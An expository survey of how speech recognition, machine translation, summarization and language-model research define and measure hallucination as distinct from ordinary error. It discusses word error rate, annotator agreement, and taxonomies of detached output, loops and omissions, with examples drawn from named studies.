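# Where ordinary error ends and fabrication begins in generative model outputs

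## The question and the terms it needs

Speech recognisers, translation systems, summarisers and large language models (the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT) all generate text, and all make mistakes. Researchers treat much of the wrong output as ordinary error, such as a misrecognised word or a mistranslated phrase. They usually call output that a system seems to have made up "hallucination", and sometimes "confabulation". They have not agreed on where ordinary error ends and hallucination begins.

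Frieske and Shi (2024), in *Hallucinations in Neural Automatic Speech Recognition*, give an example of an ordinary error and one of a fabrication. In the first, the speaker says "millimeter roughly one twenty fifth of an inch" and the recogniser outputs "miller made her roughly one twenty fifths of an inch". In the second, the speaker says "captain lake did not look at all like a london dandy now". The output begins "will you let annabel ask her if she sees what it is" and continues for another 22 words, in which a soft voice wheedles and Aunt Rachel faintly answers no.

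Both transcripts are wrong, but a listener can see how the first mistake arose, because "millimeter" and "miller made her" sound alike. Nothing in the sentence about Captain Lake leads to Annabel. Frieske and Shi give two criteria for telling a hallucination from an ordinary error. They write that the main difference lies in severity, and then that a hallucination has no connection in sound or meaning with what the speaker said. An error can easily meet one criterion without meeting the other. A recogniser that drops the word "not" from a doctor's instruction has made a severe mistake with an obvious origin. A stray "thank you" after a silence does little harm, though it has no origin in the audio.

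### Four tasks and what people check them against

The *source* is the input that an output must be faithful to. The *reference* is an answer, transcript or translation that testers treat as correct and compare the output with. An *error* is any output that is wrong by the standard of its task. *Fabrication* is invented content, whatever an author calls it, and the term doesn't imply intent. By most definitions, fabrications are a subset of errors, though there is an exception in summarization research.

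A speech recogniser turns audio into text. The audio is the source, but testers cannot compare it directly with text, so they use a transcript as the reference, and the result depends on which transcript they choose. *Beyond Word Error Rate* (2026), a comparison of current dictation systems, scores recordings of people reading from a script against the script and, separately, against what the readers actually said, including their repeats and self-corrections. Measured against the script, Google's Gemini added words equal to 3.7% of the reference, and the system from the speech company ElevenLabs added 8.1%. Measured against the spoken words, the figures fell to 1.6% and 5.7%. More than half of Gemini's apparent additions were therefore words the readers had said, but most of ElevenLabs' were not.

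In machine translation, the source is the sentence to be translated. A bilingual reader can check the output against the source, or a tester can compare it with a reference translation, though a sentence usually has several good translations. *Survey of Hallucination in Natural Language Generation* (Ji, Lee and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a Chinese sentence that means "Michael went to the bookstore on Thursday". In one bad translation Jerry does not go to the bookstore, and in another Michael goes happily with a friend. Both are good English, which is the usual difficulty. *Large Language Models Hallucination* (2025), a survey, notes that a translation can be grammatical and still have a new or irrelevant meaning, particularly when the input is ambiguous or the language has little training data.

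Extractive summarizers copy the most important sentences from a document, while abstractive summarizers rephrase it, which leaves more room for invention. Most researchers check a summary against the source document rather than against facts about the world. In an example from Ji and colleagues, an article reports that the US Food and Drug Administration approved the first Ebola vaccine in 2019, and the summary gives 2021. This is an *intrinsic* hallucination because it contradicts the source. If the summary adds that China has begun trials of a COVID-19 vaccine, and the article never mentions China, the addition is an *extrinsic* hallucination, which the source neither supports nor contradicts. Fabrications are usually errors, but an extrinsic statement may well be true.

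A language model answering a question is sometimes given supporting documents, but often it has no source text to work from, as a translator does, and people check its answer against the world. In *A Unified Definition of Hallucination*, Liu, Gangal and colleagues (2026) describe a model that names Haruki Murakami as the winner of the 2023 Nobel Prize in Literature. Jon Fosse won, and the prize records show that the model's answer is wrong even though it had no access to them while answering.

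Language models now do the other three tasks as well, so the same output can be judged by two standards. Liu and colleagues imagine a model that receives a passage placing Sherlock Holmes at 221B Baker Street and is asked where he lives. The model replies that Holmes is fictional and has no real address. A summarization researcher might call this a hallucination because it contradicts the passage, while a researcher who studies factual question answering might call it correct. Liu and colleagues would require testers to declare in advance which "reference world" counts as true and which source takes precedence when two conflict.

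### Counting errors

For speech, the standard score is the word error rate (WER). A program aligns the output with the reference and counts the words that differ (substitutions, *S*), the words missing from the output (deletions, *D*) and the extra words (insertions, *I*). It then divides the total by the number of words in the reference, *N*:

$$\text{WER} = \frac{S + D + I}{N}$$

The "millimeter" reference has eight words. The output has two substitutions, "miller" for "millimeter" and "fifths" for "fifth". It also has two insertions, "made" and "her", and no deletions. The WER is (2 + 0 + 2) / 8, or 50%.

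The Captain Lake reference has twelve words and the output has 34, with no word in common. That gives 12 substitutions and 22 insertions, and a WER of 34 / 12, about 283%. The score has no ceiling, because a system can insert any number of words. Much of the gap between 50% and 283% comes from the output's length rather than from the difference in question. If the recogniser had stopped after twelve words about Annabel, the WER would have been 100%, the same as for an empty transcript. Frieske and Shi also print an example of a loop, a failure in which a system keeps repeating a word. The speaker says "indeed ah" and the output is twelve words long, nearly all of them "ay". Its WER is 550%, almost double that of the Annabel passage, although the output gets "indeed" right.

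The formula gives every mistake the same weight. *Qualitative Evaluation of Language Model Rescoring in Automatic Speech Recognition* (2026) gives an example in which replacing a reference word with "Patricia", a word of the same grammatical category, counts as much as replacing it with "playing", which changes both the syntax and the meaning. An average over a whole test set can therefore hide a few invented passages among many small errors. *Lost in Transcription, Found in Distribution Shift* (2025) proposes a separate hallucination error rate for that reason.

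### What annotators do, and how to measure whether they agree

Where a formula fails, researchers ask annotators to label outputs according to written instructions. Maynez, Narayan and colleagues (2020) ran one of the larger studies of this kind in *On Faithfulness and Factuality in Abstractive Summarization*. They paired each of 500 BBC news articles with five one-sentence summaries, four written by machines and one by a journalist. After two pilot rounds, three annotators examined each of the 2,500 pairs. They marked every stretch of the summary that the article did not support and labelled it intrinsic or extrinsic, under strict instructions to ignore the summary's quality in other respects. Annotators later used Wikipedia and Google Search to judge whether each machine summary containing such stretches was true. The study thus assessed separately whether the article supports a statement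 and whether the statement is correct, which a single label of "hallucination" would merge.

Labels are worth little if another annotator would have chosen differently. Raw percentage agreement exaggerates how well people agree, since two annotators who guess will sometimes coincide. Cohen's kappa, which Moons and Vandervieren (2025), in *Measuring agreement among several raters*, describe as the best-known correction for chance, is

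$$\kappa = \frac{P_o - P_e}{1 - P_e}$$

where *P*ₒ is the observed agreement, the share of items on which two annotators chose the same label, and *P*ₑ is the agreement to expect by chance. To find *P*ₑ, as *Inter-Coder Agreement in One-to-Many Classification* sets out, one multiplies the two annotators' rates of using each label and adds up the products. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, 0 means no more agreement than chance would produce, and a negative value means less.

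The correction is large when one label is rare, as fabrication often is. Suppose two annotators read the same 100 faulty transcripts and each labels ten as fabrications, with five transcripts labeled by both. They agree on those five and on the 85 that neither labeled, so *P*ₒ is 0.90. By chance they would agree on 0.1 × 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.82. Kappa is therefore 0.08 / 0.18, or about 0.44. The 90% agreement doesn't show that the category is settled, because each annotator rejected half of the transcripts the other labeled as fabrications.

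Fleiss' kappa extends the idea to three or more annotators by counting the share of annotator pairs that agree. Krippendorff's alpha, another common measure, is also 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance agreement. No value marks where agreement becomes good enough. Many papers call 0.41 to 0.60 "moderate" and 0.61 to 0.80 "substantial", following a scale that the statisticians Landis and Koch proposed in 1977 without evidence for the cut-offs.

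### How the word "hallucination" travelled

Computer vision researchers were the first to use "hallucinate", and they used it approvingly, for filling in plausible detail in a blurred or damaged image. Some speech recognition researchers used it for generating recognition errors on purpose, without suggesting that the errors were of a special kind.

The present meaning of "hallucination" comes from research on machine translation. In *Hallucinations in Neural Machine Translation*, Agarwal, Wong-Fannjiang and colleagues (2018) used the word for translations "completely untethered from the source material", which they found easy to provoke. (Later authors cite the paper under the name of Katherine Lee, a co-author.) The category was narrow, and a reader who knew both languages would have had little trouble recognising a clear case.

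Maynez and colleagues applied the word "hallucination" to summarization in 2020 and changed its scope. They counted a summary as hallucinated if it contained even a short span that the document did not support. This included a mostly accurate sentence with one unsupported first name, and even a true statement if the document lacked it. *HALoGEN* (2025), a test suite for language models, still applies that rule to summaries. After that 2020 work, Ji and colleagues combined the uses of several fields into one broad definition, content that is "nonsensical or unfaithful to the provided source content".

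Definitions of hallucination for language models often no longer refer to a source text. *On the Trustworthiness of Generative Foundation Models* (2025) describes this newer usage as broader, centred on factual accuracy and not tied to any task. Liu and colleagues note that for AI agents, the term covers inappropriate actions as well as false sentences. Their own definition counts an output as a hallucination if at least one of its claims is false in the chosen reference world. By that standard, a wrong date in an otherwise sound answer is a hallucination, which leaves almost no factual mistakes to classify as ordinary errors.

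Some authors would rather replace the word "hallucination". Sui, Duede and colleagues (2024), in *Confabulation*, report three reasons for preferring "confabulation", the clinical term for filling gaps in memory with false details without intending to deceive. The term does not suggest that a language model perceives anything, it is more considerate of people with mental illness, and it describes something healthy people do every day. "Fabrication" has the advantage of not being borrowed from any illness, but Sui and colleagues also record the objection that it can suggest malice.

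### Four positions

Setting the labels aside, four ideas of the boundary remain.

- Fabrication is output with no traceable link to the source, a view that comes from research on translation and speech.
- Fabrication is any content that the source does not support, whether or not it is true, as in much summarization research.
- Fabrication is a confident answer that a language model gives without accessible knowledge of the matter.
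- Fabrication is the severe end of ordinary error, the picture suggested by Raunak, Menezes and Junczys-Dowmunt, in *The Curious Case of Hallucinations in Neural Machine Translation*, who place hallucinations at "an extreme end on the spectrum" of translation failures.

They disagree about whether the line between error and fabrication is a fact about the model or only a reader's judgment. If it is a fact about the model, the computation that produced the Annabel passage differed in kind from the one that produced "miller made her", perhaps because the audio had stopped influencing the output. Someone with access to the model's internals could then tell the two cases apart without reading either transcript. If it is only a judgment, the same process produced both, and a reader who calls one of them a fabrication is applying a threshold that another reader could reasonably put elsewhere.

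The views based on a missing link and on missing knowledge are claims about what happens inside a system, so measurements there could refute them. To apply the view based on support, an annotator compares two texts and doesn't need to know how the summarizer works. On the severity view, ordinary error and fabrication differ only in degree.

Agreement among annotators cannot by itself establish whether there is a sharp boundary between ordinary error and fabrication. People agree fairly well about who is tall, although height varies continuously. Annotators could also disagree even if there is a real break inside the model, if the outputs on either side of it look the same.

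## Speech and translation: output with no link to the source

Researchers in speech recognition and machine translation usually treat output as an ordinary mistake if it is a failed attempt to transcribe or translate something in the source, and as a fabrication if it has no link to the source. Guerreiro, Voita and Martins (2022) call this missing link *detachment* in *Looking for a Needle in a Haystack*. Several later taxonomies start from their study of German-to-English translation.

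In one of their translations, a German sentence about mobile phones that can do everything except laundry and vacuuming became "The staff were very friendly and helpful." A sentence about going up to the rooms, opening the windows and breathing deeply was translated the same way. A third, about a two-person van with a shower and toilet, also became that sentence, with an added remark about the clean and comfortable room. A wrong translation normally preserves some of the source's meaning. A reader who sees "Munich" where the original has "Nuremberg" still learns that the author named a German city. The sentence about the staff carries almost no information about its source, since three quite different sources led to it.

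Output with no link to the source may come from the training data. Guerreiro and colleagues found 44 distinct translations unrelated to their source. Only four were exact copies of sentences in the training data, but the others contained long stretches of text that occur there often.

Speech recognisers can also produce text unrelated to their input. In *Investigation of Whisper ASR Hallucinations Induced by Non-Speech Audio*, Barański, Jasiński and colleagues (2025) ran OpenAI's recogniser Whisper on 301,317 recordings without speech, including noise, silence and animal sounds. Whisper produced text for 40% of them. "Thank you" made up a quarter of this text and "thanks for watching" another tenth, which the researchers attribute to Whisper's training on video transcripts. They also cut or extended 200 recordings to various lengths. When Whisper produced text for an altered recording, it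 matched the text for the original less than a third of the time, so the sound had little to do with the wording.

The detachment view therefore classifies an output by whether it depends on the source, not by how much harm it does, so a wrong date in a contract may be an ordinary error. Guerreiro and colleagues call the mistranslation of names and dates "rather critical" in commercial systems, but they don't count it as hallucination, because the system has made "an incorrect attempt to translate" part of the sentence.

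### Speech: a link in sound or in meaning

For speech, Frieske and Shi define hallucinations as transcripts that are "semantically unrelated to the source utterance, yet still fluent and coherent". They require fluency because fluent errors are more dangerous to readers. Someone reading a lecture transcript is usually not listening to the recording, and fluent text gives them no sign of an error, as broken text would. The requirement also excludes strings of random words. They treat loops as a separate type of error.

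Frieske and Shi's definition contrasts hallucinations with mistakes linked to the source by sound or meaning, but their test covers only meaning. A program scores how similar the output is in meaning to the reference transcript. They tried splitting the text into syllables so that the score would pick up similarity in sound too, but gave this up because long sentences then scored as similar whatever they were about.

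Barański and colleagues agree with the definition but object that such connections are "difficult to estimate". The connection is easy to hear in their own example of a mishearing, "this guy" for "the sky". A harder example appears among the sample transcripts in *Lost in Transcription, Found in Distribution Shift*, which proposed a separate hallucination error rate. In a medical recording, the speaker says "probably i i had asthma", and the recogniser outputs "What about Erasmus?" The human label for this output is hallucination. But "had asthma" sounds much like "Erasmus", and a listener could explain the mistake in much the same way as "miller made her" for "millimeter".

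Barański and colleagues avoided the difficulty by using recordings without speech, where any words in the output are invented. This is a good way to collect clear cases, but it doesn't help with transcripts of real speech. Even without speech, the output is sometimes linked to the sound. The animal recordings often produced words such as "woof" and "bark", which nobody spoke but the sound evidently prompted.

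The same group later returned to real speech with a narrower rule. In *HALAS*, Barański, Jasiński and colleagues (2026) ran seven recognisers on recordings of company earnings calls, with speakers from 27 countries, and picked the segments on which the recognisers disagreed most. Ten paid annotators then marked any output, or part of one, that had "no phonetic correspondence" with the audio. They worked from the recordings, not the supplied transcripts, which they often found to be wrong.

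This rule drops meaning and fluency from the definition. It also applies to fragments, so one "okay" that nobody said is a hallucination even if the rest of the transcript is perfect. Frieske and Shi's definition was meant for whole transcripts, and a single extra word would rarely make a transcript unrelated to the speech.

The definition in *Lost in Transcription, Found in Distribution Shift* is broader in a different way. The researchers had a language model, GPT-4o mini, sort transcripts into categories by comparing them with the reference text, without the audio. They instructed it to count both invented content and "significant changes in the meaning" as hallucination, and to class loops, omissions and confusions between similar-sounding words as ordinary errors. In one example from the instructions, a doctor advises a patient to take paracetamol for fever and rest for two days, but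 the faulty transcript changes the advice to amoxicillin and immediate surgery. The researchers label this a hallucination, although half the sentence is correct and the whole is plainly about the same consultation. Frieske and Shi's definition requires a hallucination to be unrelated to the utterance, which would be an odd way to describe this transcript.

The instructions reuse Frieske and Shi's millimeter, Captain Lake and repeated "ay" examples, slightly reworded. Both teams class the millimeter example as an ordinary error and the Captain Lake example as a hallucination, but they use different rules to separate the two categories. The instructions are also unclear about cases where sound and meaning suggest different classifications. If a doctor prescribes fifteen milligrams and the transcript has fifty, the mistake is an ordinary error because the words sound alike, but also a hallucination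 because the meaning has changed significantly.

The table below applies the four definitions to three transcripts. The "shop" for "store" example comes from the instructions to GPT-4o mini, where it illustrates a transcript with no errors.

| Definition | A spoken word repeated in a loop | "Fifty" for "fifteen" | "Shop" for "store" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frieske and Shi | Separate type of error | Ordinary error | Ordinary error |
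| Barański and colleagues, 2025 | Hallucination | Ordinary error | Ordinary error |
| Barański and colleagues, 2026 | "Looping", with its own tag | Ordinary error | Hallucination |
| *Lost in Transcription, Found in Distribution Shift* | Ordinary error | Either | No error |

The researchers classify writing "shop" for "store" as anything from no error to hallucination because they disagree about what a transcript is for. The synonym is acceptable if a transcript should convey the message, but if it should record the words, "shop" is something the speaker never said. Hallucination rates from these papers therefore measure different things, even when the recogniser is the same.

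### Translation: the taxonomy of Guerreiro and colleagues

In translation there is no shared sound to fall back on, apart from names and borrowed words, and a link to the source is mostly a link in meaning. Guerreiro and colleagues distinguish three kinds of hallucination:

- *Loops*, which they call oscillatory hallucinations, are inadequate translations with erroneous repetitions. A sentence defining the term "aporia" became "Aporia is the name of aporia, which is the name of aporia."
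- *Strongly detached* translations are fluent and keep a thread of the source. A complaint that bus and subway tickets are too expensive, especially in Stockholm, became a statement that the hotel is in the centre of Stockholm, near the train station.
- *Fully detached* translations are fluent and have nothing to do with the source, like the sentence about the friendly staff.

Guerreiro and colleagues class omissions, in which the translation leaves out part of the source, as ordinary errors, along with wrong names and dates and other mistakes such as faulty word order and wrong parts of speech. They added the strongly detached class because many of the fluent hallucinations they found had some relation to the source, whereas earlier authors had assumed that such hallucinations have none.

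Hallucinations are rare in translation, and most earlier researchers had provoked them by corrupting the input or the training data. Guerreiro and colleagues wanted to find hallucinations that arise on clean text. They took 5.8 million German–English sentence pairs from a public news translation dataset and trained an ordinary translation model on two-thirds of them. They removed poorly matched pairs from the remaining third, which left about 1.3 million sentences for the model to translate.

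Nobody could read that many translations, so the researchers used ten automatic methods to find suspicious ones. Some methods compare the translation with a reference. Others look for repetition, low model confidence, or signs that the model ignored the source. The researchers took the 250 worst translations according to each method, then drew another 250 at random from roughly the worst 5,000 for each, to see how the methods behave on less extreme cases. This gave them 3,415 translations.

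Two professional translators labelled the sample after attending three one-hour tutorials and passing a test in recognising the different faults. For each item, they compared the German sentence with the English output and decided whether the translation was correct. If it wasn't, they answered yes-or-no questions about loops, strong detachment, full detachment, wrong names and omissions.

Even though the translations were chosen because they looked suspicious, 2,048 were correct. Another 1,073 had ordinary errors and 294 were hallucinations, of which 86 were loops, 90 were strongly detached and 118 were fully detached. Hallucinations made up about 9% of the sample, but that figure is a poor guide to how often the model hallucinates in normal use. Earlier studies on ordinary text reported rates between 0.2% and 2%.

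Guerreiro and colleagues acknowledge that they did not measure whether the model had stopped using the source when it produced these sentences, although the word "detached" suggests that it had. The translators judged only that the English had no visible connection with the German. A model could use the source badly and produce a sentence that no translator would connect with it.

### Three questions for telling a mistranslation from an invention

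"No visible connection" still leaves an annotator to decide what counts as a connection. The most explicit procedure comes from Dale, Voita and colleagues (2023), in *HalOmi*, a dataset of translations by Meta's NLLB-200 model in 18 directions. The languages range from German and Chinese to Kashmiri, Manipuri and Yoruba. Professional linguists wrote the guidelines, which treat a word in the translation as hallucinated if no word in the source corresponds to it. To decide whether a wrong word corresponds to some source word, the annotator asks:

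- Do the two words fall into a common category of meaning?
- Is there a semantic connection between them?
- Can the annotator think of a reasonable theory of how the source word led to this one?

If the answer is no each time, the word is a hallucination. A single yes makes it a mistranslation.

The German sentence "Der Schlüssel steckt im Schloss" means that the key is in the lock. "Schloss" can also mean "castle", and a system might translate the sentence as "The key is in the castle". Locks and castles are barely related in meaning, but the system probably chose the wrong sense of the word, so "castle" is a mistranslation. If the output is instead "The nurse's key is in the lock", "nurse" is a hallucination, although the rest of the translation is right. Nurses have no particular connection to keys or locks, nothing in the sentence relates to nursing, and no property of the German words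 explains the addition. The same reasoning applies to speech recognition if similarity in sound also counts as an explanation. If a system transcribes "sky" as "guy", the meanings are unrelated but the rhyme explains the error, so it is a mishearing.

An example in HalOmi shows how fine the distinction can be. In the English source, a hockey player had two goals and two assists in Washington's win over the Atlanta Thrashers. In the Chinese translation, he received two awards in the Atlanta game, but he did not receive any award. The annotators marked only the last clause as hallucinated. "Two awards" is also wrong, but it plausibly comes from the two goals, while nothing in the source suggests that he received no award.

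The HalOmi question about a reasonable theory is the weak point, because the answer depends on the annotator's imagination. The German sentence about mobile phones mentions laundry and vacuuming, which are jobs for hotel housekeepers, so an annotator could connect it to the output, a hotel review with friendly staff. That association may even have produced the output. The translators working for Guerreiro and colleagues nevertheless labelled it fully detached, and most readers would agree. An imaginative annotator who applied the HalOmi questions generously would find fewer hallucinations in the same text than a literal-minded one.

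Dale and colleagues also discarded translations that annotators had marked as incomprehensible, which included garbled text and output in the wrong language. They explain that readers can see that garbled text is bad and will not trust it, and that a program can detect it without the source, whereas a hallucination can be identified only by comparing it with the source. They had also prevented the model from repeating any run of four tokens (words or pieces of words), which stops most loops. Loops were one of Guerreiro's three types of hallucination, but HalOmi has no category for them.

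### Partly detached output

Detachment can be incomplete, which makes the definition harder to defend. Of the 208 fluent hallucinations that Guerreiro and colleagues found, 90 were only strongly detached. The hotel sentence kept Stockholm, and perhaps also public transport, which became the train station. "Stockholm" is a correct translation of "Stockholm" by the logic of failed attempts. Someone must then decide how much of the source sentence a translation can keep before its invented parts no longer make it a hallucination, and the idea of a missing link doesn't determine that limit.

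One solution is to judge individual words or phrases, as the annotators of HALAS and HalOmi do. But very small additions raise a new problem, which Vasileva and Sim (2026) of Language Weaver, a translation technology company, encountered in commercial translation with large language models. In *Fabricator or dynamic translator?*, they report that their quality-checking software kept giving a good rating to some translations that human translators had rated only adequate, because it missed text the language models had added. They grade fluent additions as detached, partially detached or minimally detached, and reserve the last grade for a couple of plausible words in an otherwise largely correct translation.

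In Vasileva and Sim's example, the English sentence says that "the acceleration of its nuclear and ballistic missile program" threatens world peace. The Dutch translation names North Korea in place of "its", and Vasileva and Sim point out that this could be politically insensitive. The name is an invention in the sense that the English sentence doesn't mention any country. But it is also an obvious guess at what "its" refers to, so the answer to the HalOmi question about a reasonable theory is yes. If the previous sentence of the document named North Korea, a human translator might have made the same change to help the reader.

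Vasileva and Sim regard explanatory additions as a complication. Good translators spell out acronyms and add a word of context where foreign readers need it. These additions have no counterpart in the source sentence, so an annotator who marks every word without one will also mark words in some of the best translations.

*Fact over Fiction* (2026), a study of translation from Sinhala to English, stretches the strongly detached class in the opposite direction, though it cites the taxonomy of Guerreiro and colleagues as its model. To train a detector, the researchers made artificial hallucinations by corrupting good translations, and they classed swapped names and altered numbers as "strongly detached". Guerreiro and colleagues had used wrong names and dates as their main example of what is not a hallucination. A translation with "Munich" for "Nuremberg" is therefore an ordinary error in their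 scheme but a strongly detached hallucination in *Fact over Fiction*.

### Loops and omissions

Loops fit the detachment view badly because the repeated words often come from the source. Barański and colleagues give the transcript "Welcome to the New York City City of New York City of New York". If the speaker was welcoming people to New York City, nearly every word has an origin in the audio. They still count it as a hallucination, and so would Guerreiro and colleagues. Guerreiro and colleagues note that a loop may be fully or only partly detached, but they do not subdivide loops because loops were less frequent.

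This is defensible because only the first "New York" is an attempt to transcribe something the speaker said. The speaker had moved on or stopped by the time the later ones appear. The repeated words come from the speech, but the number of repetitions doesn't. In 2026, annotators for Barański and colleagues used the tag "Looping" when the speaker had said the repeated word or phrase, and "Looping Hallucination" when the repeated material was itself invented.

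A simple test for loops also relies on counting. A program counts how often the most frequent short phrase occurs in the translation, does the same for the source, and flags the translation if its count is higher by some margin. The source count is needed because the original may itself be repetitive, as in a chorus or a list. *Mitigating Hallucinated Translations in Large Language Models with Hallucination-focused Preference Optimization* (2025) uses a test of this kind and reports that loops still made up a substantial number of the hallucinated translations it examined, so they are not confined to older translation systems.

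An omission is not fabrication if fabrication means a stretch of output with no link to the source, because a translation that only leaves out half a sentence contains no invented words. Guerreiro and colleagues classify omissions in translation as ordinary errors, and the instructions in *Lost in Transcription, Found in Distribution Shift* do the same for speech. The 2018 work that introduced the idea of untethered translations, however, sometimes counted omissions as hallucinations.

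Detachment matters, however, because it suggests that the system may have stopped using its source. A system that ignores half of its input has also stopped using that half, whether it invents something in its place or leaves it out. Dale and colleagues annotated omissions separately and found that most fully hallucinated translations were also full omissions, and most full omissions were also full hallucinations. One German fragment about verified documents became "It's just that I'm not sure what I'm saying," which is entirely invented and leaves out everything in the German. Among less extreme cases, omissions were much more common than hallucinations. In every translation direction, at least 17% of the sampled translations had an omission, whereas the minimum for hallucinations was 3%.

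Some recent work on translation avoids these difficulties by no longer using detachment from the source as the criterion. *Can LLMs Detect Intrinsic Hallucinations in Paraphrasing and Machine Translation?* (2025) defines a hallucination as an output that the source does not entail, meaning that the output could be false even if the source is true. A wrong name is therefore a hallucination, since a sentence about Nuremberg doesn't entail one about Munich. Most omissions are not, because "He bought a red car" entails "He bought a car", though leaving out "not" is an exception. In *HAT*, a dataset of 350,959 translations in 38 language pairs, Chatterjee, Li and colleagues (2026) describe hallucinations as outputs that "may be fluent yet unfaithful to the source content". This description doesn't require fluency, and it covers more than outputs with no link to the source, since an ordinary mistranslation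 has such a link and is still unfaithful.

### Language models as translators

A conventional translation model can only translate, well or badly, but a large language model receives a written instruction to translate and may do something else. Wu, Liu and colleagues (2025) argue in *Challenging Multilingual LLMs* that definitions of hallucination based on the source are therefore "no longer sufficient". They also count detachment from the instruction, defining a hallucination as any output that violates the constraints set by the instruction or the source.

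In this taxonomy, source detachment covers repetition and added content. The Chinese translation of "So I got a Sky Q Mini Box for upstairs" adds that the speaker bought the box on Tmall, a Chinese shopping site. Instruction detachment covers text left untranslated and text in the wrong language. One model that was asked for Japanese translated "Small arms" and two dates into Chinese.

That Chinese translation conveys exactly what the English source says, unlike the sentence about the friendly staff. It still fails the task, and a user who needed Japanese could rightly complain, but every part of it is linked to the source. Calling it a hallucination ignores the idea that made the word useful in translation research, which is that the output has no link to the source.

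The change in definition affects the figures a good deal. Wu and colleagues had four commercial language models produce about 16 million translations from English into 11 languages. Three other models judged the translations, and those that at least two judges suspected of hallucination could go to five linguists for checking and sorting. This produced a collection of 5,435 hallucinations. Output in the wrong language accounted for 69% of those by GPT-4o mini and 67% of those by Gemini 2.0 Flash, while added content accounted for 69% of those by Alibaba's Qwen3-Max. The older definition would exclude most of the GPT-4o mini and Gemini cases but keep most of Qwen's, so a ranking of the models could depend on the definition used.

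There was also a practical reason for a new collection. Wu and colleagues found that leading language models hallucinated on almost none of the sentences in the datasets from the era of conventional translation systems, including those by Guerreiro and colleagues and by Dale and colleagues. Output with no connection to the source had become rare in these tests, and the remaining failures were of other kinds.

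*Finding the Translation Switch* (Wu, Liu and colleagues, 2026), a later paper by much the same group, uses a broader definition that counts any failure to follow the translation instruction as a form of hallucination, including refusals, empty output and irrelevant text. A language model checks for particular faults using separate prompts. Under one prompt, which keeps the earlier criterion almost unchanged, the judge must report a translation whose core meaning "completely deviates from the source" and pass one that corresponds to the source imperfectly. Others cover untranslated passages, needless repetition and the wrong language. The paper reports a single hallucination rate, which was 19% for Gemma 2 2B, a small Google model, translating from English into Chinese. That figure alone doesn't show how many of those translations had lost the meaning of the source.

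Refusals are the oddest members of the enlarged category. Vasileva and Sim class them as detached because almost nothing in a refusal translates the source. In one example, the source is a user's complaint, with swearing, about a file that will not open. The language model apologises, explains that the phrase contains strong profanity and offers to translate a politer version. Its description of the source is correct, and it would presumably have translated a harmless sentence. They also class as detached a reply to the input "1/3", in which the model says that a fraction needs no translation and then offers a way to write it in Japanese. Both outputs fail as translations, although in each case the model was responding to what the source contained.

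## Summarization: content the source does not support

An annotator can check a translation by looking for words that correspond to nothing in the source, because a good translation has a counterpart for nearly everything. This doesn't work for summaries. A summarizer has to leave out most of the document, then merge and reword the rest, so even a good summary has few exact counterparts in the source. Bad summaries usually stay on topic, so nearly every sentence in them has some link to the document, and a test for missing links would not catch them.

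Maynez and colleagues give the example of a BBC article about Zac Goldsmith, who had just won the Conservative nomination for mayor of London. One system's summary began "UKIP leader Nigel Goldsmith has been elected as the new mayor of London". Goldsmith, the mayoralty and the rival party UKIP all appear in the article. "Nigel" does not, but it can be explained by Nigel Farage, who led UKIP at the time. An annotator using the HalOmi questions from translation could therefore explain every word as a failed attempt at something in the source, even though the sentence reports that a nonexistent man won an election that had not yet happened.

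### Support instead of connection

Maynez and colleagues asked whether the document supports each part of the summary, and they counted unsupported additions as hallucinations even when they were true. They did not count paraphrases or anything a reader can infer from the document.

It is hard to say where inference ends and hallucination begins. If an article mentions Barack Obama and the office of the President of the United States but doesn't connect the two, Maynez and colleagues count "President Obama" as a hallucination, although few readers would notice the gap. Summaries of conversations are even harder to judge, because speakers leave so much unsaid. *Analyzing LLM Behavior in Dialogue Summarization* (2024) introduces a separate category, "circumstantial inference", for statements that rest on indirect evidence in a dialogue. Suppose a woman asks her husband to buy nappies on the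 way home, and the summary mentions their baby, though neither of them said they had one. The paper argues that this may be a reasonable inference, although researchers had traditionally treated such statements as inconsistencies.

Maynez and colleagues divide hallucinations by where the material comes from. An *intrinsic* hallucination misuses material from the document. For example, another summary of the Goldsmith article calls his rival Sadiq Khan a "former London mayor". Khan and the office both appear in the article, but nothing in it confirms that he had ever been mayor. An *extrinsic* hallucination adds material from outside the document, such as the name "Nigel".

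The definitions by Ji and colleagues, which later became standard, separate intrinsic from extrinsic statements by whether the source contradicts them. This can reverse the earlier classification. The claim that Khan was once mayor becomes extrinsic if nothing in the article rules it out. "Nigel" becomes intrinsic because the article gives Goldsmith's first name as Zac.

The original version is close to the detachment view, applied to single words. It treats intrinsic hallucinations as slips in handling the document and extrinsic ones as inventions. Maynez and colleagues suspected that the two kinds have different causes. They thought a model with a poor representation of the document would tend to produce intrinsic hallucinations, while a model that made too little use of the document as it wrote would behave more like a language model continuing a text freely, and would tend to produce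 extrinsic ones. The later version depends only on the logical relation between the summary and the source. A wrong date that contradicts the source is intrinsic whether the system took it from another sentence or invented it.

### How often summaries add things

In the study of 500 BBC articles, depending on the system, 73% to 79% of the machine summaries contained a hallucination that all three annotators marked. Extrinsic hallucinations appeared in 63% to 72% of the machine summaries and intrinsic ones in 17% to 20%.

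The journalists' own summaries did no better. Annotators found hallucinations in 77% of them, though only 7% had an intrinsic one. This is largely because the dataset uses the introductory sentences of BBC articles as summaries of the rest, and a journalist needn't repeat in the body what the introduction already said. Ji and colleagues point out that training on such mismatched pairs can encourage a model to write things that its source doesn't contain. "Hallucination" here can't mean "fabrication", since that would imply that professional journalists fabricate about as often as the summarizers of 2020.

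Maynez and colleagues presumed that the journalists' additions were true and had annotators check only the ones made by the summarization systems. Over 90% of these additions, called extrinsic hallucinations, were wrong. The best system was built on Google's language model BERT, and 26.9% of its summaries were faithful to the article, while another 7.8% were unfaithful but true.

Later language models add far less. In *HALoGEN*, GPT-3.5 classified only 3% of the individual facts in GPT-4's summaries as unsupported by the source. This figure isn't directly comparable with the earlier ones because it is a share of facts rather than summaries. When the document is a whole book, most faithfulness errors are still additions. *Towards a Holistic and Automated Evaluation Framework for Multi-Level Comprehension of LLMs* (2025) reports that 95% of the faithfulness errors in such summaries were extrinsic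 and 5% intrinsic. It interprets this as a tendency of current models to generate plausible but unfounded content. But it is difficult to establish that nothing in a book supports a statement, and a checker that overlooked the supporting passage would count a faithful statement as an extrinsic error.

### True statements that the document lacks

Cao, Dong and Cheung (2021), in *Hallucinated but Factual! Inspecting the Factuality of Hallucinations in Abstractive Summarization*, found many more true additions. In one example, an article about asylum seekers refers to "Mr Juncker", and the summary calls him European Commission President Jean-Claude Juncker. His first name and title are not in the article, but both are correct, and they help a reader who has forgotten who he is.

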